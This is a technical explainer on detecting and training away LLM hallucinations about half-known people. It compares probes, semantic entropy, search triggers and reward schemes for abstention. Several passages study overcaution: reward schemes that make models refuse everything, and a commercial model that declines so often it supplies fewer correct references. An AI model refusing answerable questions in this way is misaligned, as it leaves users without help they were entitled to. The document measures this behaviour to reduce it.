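Such a gate can stop answers about people the model has never seen, but the physicist named in forty author lists may well pass it, because her name is familiar and only the facts are missing. In the earlier worked example, which uses invented figures, only 8% of false answers were about unseen people, so a gate that blocked every unseen name and no others would leave the other 92%. A stricter gate that also blocked moderately familiar people would prevent another 11.25 false answers per 100 questions, but it would also remove 6.25 correct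 ones. Moving the threshold can't block these false answers while keeping the correct ones, because both are about the same people.

The Bielik models that Brzezinka tested had the same problem, since they often got facts wrong about athletes they recognized.

### Risk and coverage

A gate that declines more questions usually lets fewer errors through, so comparing two gates at a single setting can be misleading. Risk-coverage curves show how they compare at every setting. Coverage is the share of questions the assistant answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong.

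To draw the curve, a tester ranks the questions from the highest score to the lowest, lets the assistant answer only the top one, then the top two, and so on, and records the risk each time. Suppose a model would get three of five questions right. Gate A and gate B rank them differently:

| Coverage | Next question under A | Risk under A | Next question under B | Risk under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
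| 20% | Right | 0% | Wrong | 100% |
| 40% | Right | 0% | Right | 50% |
| 60% | Wrong | 33% | Right | 33% |
| 80% | Right | 25% | Wrong | 50% |
| 100% | Wrong | 40% | Right | 40% |

The area under the curve is the average of the five risks, which is 0.20 for A and 0.55 for B. Lower is better, unlike with AUROC. Ranking the questions at random would give 0.40 on average, the model's error rate when it answers everything. A perfect gate, which puts all the right answers first, would score 0.13 rather than zero, because the curve also covers settings at which the assistant has to answer questions it gets wrong.

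The area therefore depends on the model as well as the gate, and a score of 0.80 could be excellent for a model that is nearly always wrong. A deployer also uses only one point on the curve. Gate A makes no errors at 40% coverage, but the assistant then declines one question it would have answered correctly.

### Gates before and after the answer

In the study that steered Gemma 4, Brzezinka also compared seven gates on four models, using the same 320 real and invented Polish names as in the comparison by popularity decile. Three gates act before the model writes anything, and the best of these was a probe that reads the model's activations at the end of the question. The other four need at least one finished answer. The best of them was semantic entropy, which here measured how much five answers to the same question differed in meaning.

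The table gives the area under the risk-coverage curve for these two gates. The second column is the error rate with no gate, which is also the expected area for a random gate.

| Model | No gate | Probe, before the answer | Semantic entropy, after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik-11B | 0.841 | 0.701 | 0.697 |
| PLLuM-12B | 0.922 | 0.852 | 0.811 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.978 | 0.923 | 0.944 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.600 | 0.712 | 0.381 |
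| Average | 0.835 | 0.797 | 0.708 |

All four gates that read the answer had a better average than the probe, with scores from 0.708 to 0.773. But that advantage comes mainly from Gemma, because the judge usually counted its refusals as correct. The probe gave its lowest scores to unfamiliar names, and Gemma mostly declined to answer questions about them, so the probe was penalized for predicting that Gemma didn't know them. Among the questions Gemma answered, no gate could separate the right answers from the wrong ones.

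Without Gemma, the probe averages 0.825 and semantic entropy averages 0.817, which is nearly a tie. The other three gates that read the answer score between 0.86 and 0.90, and they may do better in their original form, because Brzezinka had to rebuild them from published descriptions and change some details.

Even with the better gates, the assistant would still be wrong nearly every time it answers about these names. Qwen got only 7 of the 320 names right, so a perfect gate would score about 0.90, and the probe's 0.923 is close to that.

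Another problem is that the probe's score estimates whether a name is real, while a deployer wants to know whether the model's answer will be right. Brzezinka trained the probe to recognize real names, using the most popular ones as positive examples, and then calibrated it so that a score of 0.9 should mean a 90% chance that the name is real. As a forecast of whether the answer would be right, the score was off by 0.41 to 0.64 on average. Recalibrating it on actual errors cut the gap to 0.06 or less, but giving every name the average error rate would have matched that.

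Whether the score flags a half-known name depends largely on the model. Bielik's score follows popularity, so a half-known person might land in the middle of the scale, where a strict gate would catch them. Gemma's score hardly follows popularity, so the physicist could pass as easily as a national celebrity. The score also partly reflects a name's spelling. A classifier given only the letters separated real names from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.786, compared with 0.859 to 0.934 for the probe.

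Using pageviews to decide whether the model should answer takes less work than using a probe, and it also works with closed models. Brzezinka describes popularity as a strong baseline, although in Bielik and Qwen the familiarity score still helped predict errors after adjusting for pageviews and the kind of entity. Either method will make the model decline more often for obscure people, including those it could have described correctly.

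### Semantic entropy

Repeating a question exposes guesses that change, but comparing the replies word by word would treat "Paris" and "It's Paris" as a disagreement. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, solved this by sampling ten answers and grouping those with the same meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a language model or a smaller specialized model decides. In its simplest version, which needs only the text of the answers, the score is

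semantic entropy = −Σ p ln p

where p is the share of the answers in each group. If a model places the physicist's doctorate at Heidelberg five times, Munich three times and Geneva twice, the score is 1.03. It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed.

Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy identified wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790. Asking the model whether its answer was true gave 0.698, and a measure based on the probability of the exact wording gave 0.691. The models were versions of Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral, all now old. The grouping step can raise false alarms. A Llama model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service sometimes gave the year and sometimes the full date. The software counted these as different answers because a year doesn't imply a day.

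Farquhar and colleagues also tested their method on biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other biographical material online, so they resemble half-known people more closely than the subjects of trivia questions do. GPT-4 wrote the biographies, and software split them into 150 claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, GPT-4 answered each question three more times, and the software measured the disagreement. This identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. But a biography with forty claims needs at least 120 extra answers, even with one question per claim, which is too much computation for most deployers to run on every reply.

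### Errors the model repeats

Semantic entropy gives a score of zero to a wrong answer that the model repeats every time. Farquhar and colleagues say this clearly and use "confabulation" only for wrong answers that vary arbitrarily. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, however, recommends the method as a safety gate in medicine and describes an answer as more trustworthy when the samples agree.

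Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested how well several methods separate right answers from errors that a model repeats and from errors that vary. They asked trivia and science questions, drew 15 extra answers to each, and called an error self-consistent if all the extra answers meant the same as the original wrong one. For four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied and 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones.

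The low scores follow almost directly from the definition, since an error counted as self-consistent only if the answers agreed. Some scores probably fell below 0.5 because correct answers sometimes vary a little. A probe trained on the model's activations also lost accuracy, which is more informative. When trained and tested on the same kind of question, it scored 0.86 to 0.96 on varying errors and 0.75 to 0.86 on repeated ones.

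On the science questions, varying errors became much rarer as Qwen and Llama models grew, while repeated errors stayed about as common or became slightly more so. Repeated errors therefore make up a greater share of a larger model's errors, and checks based on agreement catch a smaller share.

A second model can help detect repeated errors, because different models tend to repeat different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated a wrong answer. Tan and colleagues had a second model read the first one's answer, trained a probe on the second model's activations, and combined its score with that of a probe on the first model. This raised the AUROC on repeated errors to between 0.81 and 0.93. The method requires the second model's weights, and combining the probes also requires the first model's.

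Checking an answer against a second model may work less well for people the first model knows little about. The second model may know no more about a given physicist than the first, and if both tend to place European physicists at Heidelberg, they will agree on that guess.

### Flagging details during writing

*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) describes a probe that scores each token, as the model writes it, for signs that it is unsupported. The researchers had several open models write long answers full of names, dates and citations. Claude 4 Sonnet, with web search, then marked each detail as supported or not, and the researchers trained the probe to predict these marks from the model's activations. A detail's score is the highest among its tokens, because often only one token is wrong, such as the last digits of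 a birth year.

For Llama 3.3 70B, the probe separated invented details from supported ones with an AUROC of 0.87. A version that also trained a small set of extra weights inside the model reached 0.90. Semantic entropy, adapted to long text, scored 0.71. The extra weights can change what the model writes, but training with a penalty for such changes kept its output nearly the same.

These figures are somewhat uncertain because the training marks contain mistakes. A human checker agreed with Claude on 84% of 50 details. In a test with planted errors, Claude caught 81% of them but also flagged 16% of the correct details.

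When the better version of the probe is set to flag 10% of correct details, it catches about 70% of invented ones. In a biography with 30 correct details and 10 invented ones, it would flag about 7 of the invented details and 3 of the correct ones, which could help a reader decide what to check. The probe works less well for deciding whether the model should answer at all. The researchers stopped Llama's answer and substituted an admission of ignorance as soon as any token scored too high. This made Llama more accurate on the questions it still answered, but reducing false answers by a meaningful amount also eliminated about half of the correct ones.

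The method is designed to catch invented details, such as a paper that doesn't exist. Many errors about half-known people instead link real things wrongly, such as linking the physicist to Heidelberg, a real university. Obeso and colleagues name these wrong links as the main gap in their approach, though Claude sometimes marked the whole phrase as false in such cases, so the probe learned to catch some of them. The biography prompts they used for training asked about famous people, so the probe may also behave differently on names the model barely knows.

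The probe doesn't depend on disagreement between answers, so it may catch an error even when the model repeats it. Tan and colleagues' probes also read activations and did worse on repeated errors than on varying ones, which suggests that this probe would too.

Probes also worked on text from other models, usually losing only 0.02 to 0.04 in AUROC. The deployer of a closed model could therefore check its output with a probe on an open model, though this would take extra compute. In the experiment, probes did less well when the model that wrote the text was larger than the model checking it, perhaps because the larger model states true facts that the smaller one never learned. A probe might flag a correct but obscure detail about the physicist for that reason.

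### When to search

If the assistant searches, it doesn't need to estimate what the model knows. Mallen and colleagues, who built PopQA, proposed searching only when the popularity of a question's subject falls below a threshold. For people the model recognizes but knows little about, this is safer than a trigger based on the model's own sense of familiarity. The physicist has no Wikipedia article, so a popularity rule would trigger a search even if the model recognizes her name. The rule will also trigger searches for some researchers the model knows well, but the only harm is an unnecessary search.

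Some newer systems decide when to search. *Retrieval as Generation* (2026) describes GRIP, a model trained to start searches while it writes. Across five question sets, GRIP averaged 1.24 searches per question, while another system, R1-Searcher, averaged more than five. GRIP searched 1.58 times per question on PopQA, which has many questions about obscure subjects, and 0.76 times on a set of real Google queries. This difference suggests that GRIP searches more when it knows less. It doesn't show whether GRIP searches for the particular names it recognizes but knows little about, because PopQA mixes famous and obscure subjects.

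A deployer could also search whenever a question asks for a specific fact about a named person, without relying on the model's judgment. *Knowing the Store* (2026) offers some indirect support. It found that, in the stored memories of AI agents, fetching records by the names in a request worked as well without a model's judgment as with it. Matching names is easier in a small private store than on the web, where several people can have the same name.

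A search for the physicist may return only the author lists of her forty papers. If the assistant then guesses her university, it makes the same error as before, except that its answer now cites sources. After a search, the assistant should therefore give a fact only if it finds that fact about the right person on a retrieved page, and otherwise decline.

### When the model resists the source

An assistant that finds the right page may still answer from what it learned in training. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, tested whether this happens more for familiar names. For each of 122 kinds of question, such as a country's capital, they took 50 real entities and 50 invented ones. They put 600 statements, many of them false, before each question and measured how much the model's predicted answer changed. An entity's susceptibility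 is the average change across the statements, so a score of zero means no statement made any difference.

Most of the reported tests used the 6.9-billion-parameter version of Pythia. Susceptibility was significantly lower for real entities than for invented ones in 73 of the 122 kinds of question when the model could answer freely, and in 61 when it had to answer yes or no. The difference generally grew with model size. Susceptibility also fell slightly as the entity and the correct answer appeared together more often in the training text (correlation of −0.23).

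This finding is early and limited. Only 6 of the 600 statements mentioned any given entity, so the score mostly reflects how easily statements about other entities distract the model. Moreover, deployers care about whether the model resists true statements, since resisting false ones is desirable.

The last correlation is somewhat reassuring about half-known people, because it depends on how often a name appeared with the answer, and the physicist's name never appeared with her university. A model with no stored answer has little information that could conflict with a page that gives one, so it may accept her university about as readily as it would for an invented person. For the same reason, it would accept the swimmer's birthplace if the search returned the wrong woman. Du and colleagues didn't test names that are common in the training text but rarely appear with facts, so both predictions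 are inferences.

### Methods compared

The last column describes what each method would probably do with a name like the physicist's, based on the results above and on the tests of Gottesman and Geva's knowledge probe.

| Method | Cost per question | Information used | Behaviour on a half-known name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity threshold | One database lookup | Pageviews or a similar count | Blocks the name or triggers a search, even for facts the model knows |
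| Familiarity probe | One pass through the model, before any answer | Activations at the end of the question | May let the name through, depending on the model |
| Knowledge probe | One pass through the model, before any answer | Activations for the name | Better aimed, but tends to score little-known entities too high |
| Semantic entropy | Five to ten answers, plus grouping | Differences in meaning between answers | Catches guesses that change and misses those that repeat |
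| Obeso and colleagues' probe | Little beyond writing the answer | Activations for each token | Flags many invented titles and dates, but probably fewer real places wrongly linked to the person |
| Second model's probe | One reading of the answer by another model | Activations of one or both models | Catches some repeated errors, unless both models share a default guess |
| Search for every specific fact | At least one search, plus reading the results | Outside text | Finds the fact if a page states it, but can pick up a namesake's details |

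## Training a model to decline when only the name is familiar

A gate decides which of a finished model's answers reach the user. Developers can also train the model itself to decide when to answer, during the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example replies, so its threshold for answering depends on which example questions have "I don't know" as their reply. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of reply more common. The threshold then depends on how a refusal scores compared with a wrong answer. Neither method gives the model an explicit rule such as "answer if you are 75% sure".

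### Known, unknown and sometimes right

To write such examples, a developer first has to find out what the model knows, usually by asking it. R-Tuning, a method from 2024 that several later studies use for comparison, has the model answer each training question. It then adds a statement that the model is sure if the answer was right, or unsure if it was wrong.

Questions that the model gets right only some of the time are neither clearly known nor clearly unknown. A common solution is to sample several answers and count the question as known if any of them is right. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) drew 256 answers per question for one of its comparison methods. Suppose a model knows nothing about the physicist's doctorate but guesses Bologna, the right answer, once in thirty attempts. With one sampled answer, the question would almost always count as unknown. With eight, it would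 count as known 24% of the time, and with 256, practically always. Counting it as known would encourage the model to keep guessing about her. A developer could reduce this problem by checking how often the model gives the same answer for invented physicists.

*Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) notes that this kind of training can leave a model refusing too often or still making things up. It instead takes its labels from the model's internal beliefs.

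### Fine-tuning on facts the model did not know

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) sorted facts into four grades by how reliably a model recalled them. They asked a version of PaLM 2, an older Google model, questions built from Wikidata. The model answered each question 170 times, 10 times with its most probable words and 160 times with some randomness. A fact was highly known if the most probable answers were all right (24% of questions), maybe known if only some of them were right (23%), weakly known if only the random answers were ever right (17%), and unknown if no answer was right (36%).

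One weakly known fact was the occupation of Scott McGrew, a journalist. The model's most probable answers included "film director" and "actor", and "journalist" appeared only among the randomly sampled ones. There are few common occupations, so the model may have had a faint memory of McGrew or may have guessed correctly by chance, and even four grades can't distinguish those cases.

The researchers then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized datasets with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, and they did little damage if training stopped early. When training continued until the model had learned them all, it got worse at recalling facts it already knew. After long training on unknown facts alone, it answered only 56% of highly known test questions correctly, compared with 98% after training on highly known facts. The damage also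 spread to kinds of questions not in the training set.

Training on maybe-known facts, one of the middle grades, gave the best overall accuracy, 43.6%, compared with 40.5% for highly known facts. Nearly all of that gain came from test questions in the middle grades. Discarding uncertain examples to get clean labels may therefore reduce the model's ability to retrieve facts it only partly knows.

Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know" in a training set that was half known and half unknown questions. The resulting model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, whereas the model trained on the real answers responded to all of them and got 43.0% right. Out of every 100 questions, the model trained to refuse gave about 7 fewer correct answers and 35 fewer false ones, which is an improvement unless a refusal does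 nearly as much harm as a false answer. The test covered one model and short answers only.

R-Tuning can have the problem found in these experiments. In the version that *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) describes, the model trains on the correct answers to questions it got wrong, each marked as unsure, so it learns new facts and caution at the same time.

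### One kind of fact at a time

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, asked whether it matters which facts are new. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, death year, major and university, and trained a small Qwen model on biographies of 2,000 of them. They then fine-tuned it on questions about 1,000 of those 2,000 and tested it on the other 1,000. For one kind of fact at a time, they replaced the fine-tuning questions with questions about the 1,000 people left out of the biographies.

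Accuracy on that kind of fact fell from 54% to 25% on average, although the model had read all the tested facts. Accuracy on the other three kinds barely changed, and on real Wikidata questions it fell from about 20% to 16%. The damage appeared slowly if some known facts of the same kind stayed in the training set. Without them, even a small number of unknown facts did a lot of harm. A few questions about the doctorates of people the model doesn't know could therefore teach it to guess everyone's doctorate, if the fine-tuning set contains no doctorates it knows.

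After training on unknown facts, the model paid less attention to the person's name when it answered, and its accuracy fell along with that attention. Adding known facts at the end of training, up to a fifth of the total, restored most of the lost attention and accuracy. The researchers measured lost accuracy and never let the model decline, so the study doesn't show how to teach refusals. But it suggests that a training set for refusals should include answerable examples of every kind of question it covers.

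### What a model falls back on

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed that when a model doesn't know an answer, it falls back on the replies that were paired with unfamiliar questions in its fine-tuning data. They tested this with Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. In one fine-tuning set, the correct answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In another, half were B and half were C. As test questions became less familiar, guesses from the model trained on the first set approached an even spread over the four letters, and guesses from the model trained on the second approached half B and half C.

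They then used trivia questions, measuring unfamiliarity by how many of 12 sampled answers were wrong. A model trained to reply "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions declined more as test questions became less familiar. Another model, trained on the same number of "I don't know" replies assigned to random questions, declined about equally often at every level. A model learns to decline based on whatever distinguishes the questions that get that reply in training. If all of those questions are about strangers and all the answered ones are about celebrities, the name's familiarity is enough to tell them apart, and the model can learn to decline without checking whether it knows the fact. It would then probably invent a doctorate for the physicist. Kang and colleagues did not test this, and they list partly familiar questions as an open problem.

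For biographies, the researchers wanted the model to leave out details it didn't know. They used reinforcement learning with 2 points for each true claim and −3 for each false one, and a second model, the reward model, estimated these scores. A reward model trained on text from GPT-3.5 overestimated the scores of biographies of unfamiliar people because it couldn't recognize the false claims. One trained on Llama's own text did not, since its unfamiliar examples mostly had low scores. The share of true claims in the biographies was 47% after supervised fine-tuning alone, 53% with the reward model trained on GPT-3.5's text and 64% with the one trained on Llama's.

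The cautious version produced far fewer false facts and at least as many true ones at every level of familiarity. Asked about the film *The Whales of August*, it said only that the film is about two elderly sisters living together in Maine, while the fine-tuned model added a fictional town and the cast. This approach works better than a flat refusal for people the model knows only a little about, because the model can describe the physicist's field and leave out her doctorate.

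### What a wrong answer should cost

Developers choose training methods partly by how models score on public benchmarks. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". Under this scoring, a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than a refusal. A model that always guesses will outrank an otherwise identical model that says "I don't know" when unsure, even if the tester also publishes a separate hallucination score.

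They propose that each question state a confidence target t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right is worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, and one with a 70% chance is worth 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so the model should decline. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for this target, but that penalty matches a target of two thirds.)

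By the same reasoning, any training reward sets a threshold for answering. If a correct answer gets C points, declining gets D and a wrong answer gets W, then answering has a higher expected reward than declining when the chance of being right is above (D − W)/(C − W).

| Scoring | Correct | Declining | Wrong | Answering pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most benchmarks | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Wei and colleagues | 1 | 0 | −1 | 50% |
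| Kang and colleagues, trivia | 2 | 0 | −3 | 60% |
| Kalai and colleagues, t = 0.75 | 1 | 0 | −3 | 75% |
| Kalai and colleagues, t = 0.9 | 1 | 0 | −9 | 90% |

Kang and colleagues also trained models with a score of −3 for declining, the same as for a wrong answer. That lowers the threshold for answering to zero, and those models guessed on unfamiliar questions.

A threshold works only if the model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a familiar name makes a model 80% confident in its answer about a person's doctorate, it will answer even at t = 0.75, though such answers are right only 3% of the time. Repeated penalties for wrong answers should eventually lower that confidence, but only if the training questions include people like the physicist.

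### Rewarding refusals

Wei and colleagues used the scores of 1, 0 and −1 to train two open models, Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (7 billion). Without search, averaged over four question sets, Llama's false answers fell from 53% to 21% of questions, while its correct answers fell only from 32% to 31%. Qwen's false answers fell from 61% to 13%, and its correct answers from 23% to 19%. R-Tuning cut correct answers much more, to 20% for Llama and 10% for Qwen.

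Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *KARL* that this scoring can make a model refuse everything. The training algorithm has the model write a group of replies to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In a group that contains only wrong answers and refusals, every refusal scores above average. Early in training, such groups greatly outnumber those with both refusals and correct answers, so the model learns to refuse in general. Once every reply is a refusal, all the scores are equal and learning stops.

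Their method, KARL, rewards a refusal only if no reply in the group is correct. Otherwise, it penalizes refusals as heavily as errors. It also begins with a stage in which many questions reward only correct answers, so that the model first learns to retrieve what it has stored. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on two sets, Natural Questions (real Google queries) and TriviaQA, as percentages of all questions:

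| Training | Natural Questions: correct | Declined | False | TriviaQA: correct | Declined | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, but told to decline if unsure | 39 | 6 | 55 | 72 | 1 | 27 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 56 | 0 | 44 | 77 | 0 | 23 |
| R-Tuning | 25 | 57 | 18 | 55 | 36 | 9 |
| Wei and colleagues' scoring | 35 | 54 | 12 | 61 | 32 | 6 |
| KARL | 43 | 41 | 17 | 68 | 24 | 9 |

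On TriviaQA, Wei and colleagues' scoring raised refusals by 31 points and lowered correct answers by 10, so about a third of the new refusals were needless. For KARL, about a sixth were. Even KARL lost many correct answers on Natural Questions, where the same model reached 56% correct when only correct answers counted, though some of those were probably lucky guesses.

Which method is better depends on the penalty for a false answer. On Natural Questions, KARL gets about 8 more answers right per 100 questions than Wei and colleagues' scoring and about 5 more wrong, so it scores higher when the penalty is below 1.5 points (a threshold of t = 0.6) and lower at t = 0.75. Gao and colleagues rank the methods by a reliability score from an earlier study, and that score favours KARL. The results also vary between implementations. In Wei and colleagues' own run, the model got 44% of Natural Questions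 right and 31% wrong, against 35% and 12% in this comparison.

KARL's rule has the same weakness as labels based on repeated sampling. If one reply in a group happens to guess correctly that the physicist studied at Bologna, the training penalizes every refusal in that group. *REIN* (2026) uses a similar rule but notes that such a test measures what the model can currently produce, not what its weights contain.

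Other researchers adjust the reward for refusing as training proceeds. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which studies models that search the web, reduces this reward on questions the model is more likely to get right, and adds a penalty to stop it from refusing everything. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for refusing cuts wrong answers without severe losses, particularly in larger models. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) is more pessimistic and presents the collapse into refusal as a caveat to Kalai and colleagues' proposal. It points to work by Damani and others, who reward a model both for being right and for stating its confidence accurately.

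*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) comes closest to testing obscure names. After reinforcement learning, Qwen3-8B declined 55% of the questions in PopQA, which has many little-known subjects. It would otherwise have got most of those questions wrong, and its accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms. The pooled figures don't show whether the remaining false answers are mostly about half-known people, but PopQA records each subject's popularity, so researchers could easily break the results down that way.

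### Refusals in current commercial models

All the models in the table and in Wei and colleagues' study are small, so the figures are weak evidence about the strongest commercial systems. Some independent tests of those systems count refusals separately from errors. In Topaz and colleagues' test of biomedical references, Claude Opus 4.8 invented slightly fewer papers than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (10% of requests against 13%), but it declined so often that it named a real paper in at most 38% of requests, against 77% for Sonnet. If any real paper earns one point, Sonnet 4.5 scores higher unless a false reference loses more than about 13 points, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 93%. The comparison may be unfair to Opus, because many of the passages may not have had a matching real paper.

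These totals don't show whether Opus declined mainly when it knew little. Li's benchmark sorts questions by obscurity, and Claude Sonnet 4 declined far more often on it than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but both of those models date from 2025. Wang and Song tested newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, but only on very famous and invented people, not on people like the physicist.

To show that a model handles half-known names well, a developer would have to publish the model's shares of correct, false and declined answers at several levels of familiarity, including invented names. A single hallucination rate can improve because the model declines more questions about names it doesn't recognize, even if it still makes up biographies of people it half knows.

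### The cost of a stricter threshold

In the earlier worked example, the model got 25 of 100 questions about moderately familiar people right, got 45 wrong and declined 30, so 36% of its answers were right (25 out of 70). At t = 0.75, answering scores 25 − 3 × 45 = −110 points. A model that can't tell which of its answers are right should therefore decline all 100 questions, which removes 45 false answers and 25 correct ones.

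A model does better if it can partly tell the questions it would get right from those it would get wrong. If it declined 40 of the 45 it would get wrong and 5 of the 25 it would get right, it would give 20 correct answers and 5 wrong ones, for a score of 20 − 3 × 5 = 5 points. Training can raise the threshold for answering just by making refusals more attractive, but it reaches this result only if the model learns to decide based on whether it knows the particular fact.

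One way to teach this would be to pair two questions about the same person in the training set, one that the model can answer correctly, such as one about her field, and one that it can't, such as one about her doctorate. Both questions contain the same name, so the model can't use the name's familiarity to decide which to decline. Given what Dang and colleagues found, the set would also need questions about doctorates that the model can answer correctly. None of the training studies described here tested such pairs, and the training might work less well on names outside the training set.

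Even if the pairs worked, the model would sometimes decline when it had the answer. Suppose one conference page had left it with a 60% chance of naming the physicist's university correctly. If the threshold for answering were 75%, it would say that it didn't know.
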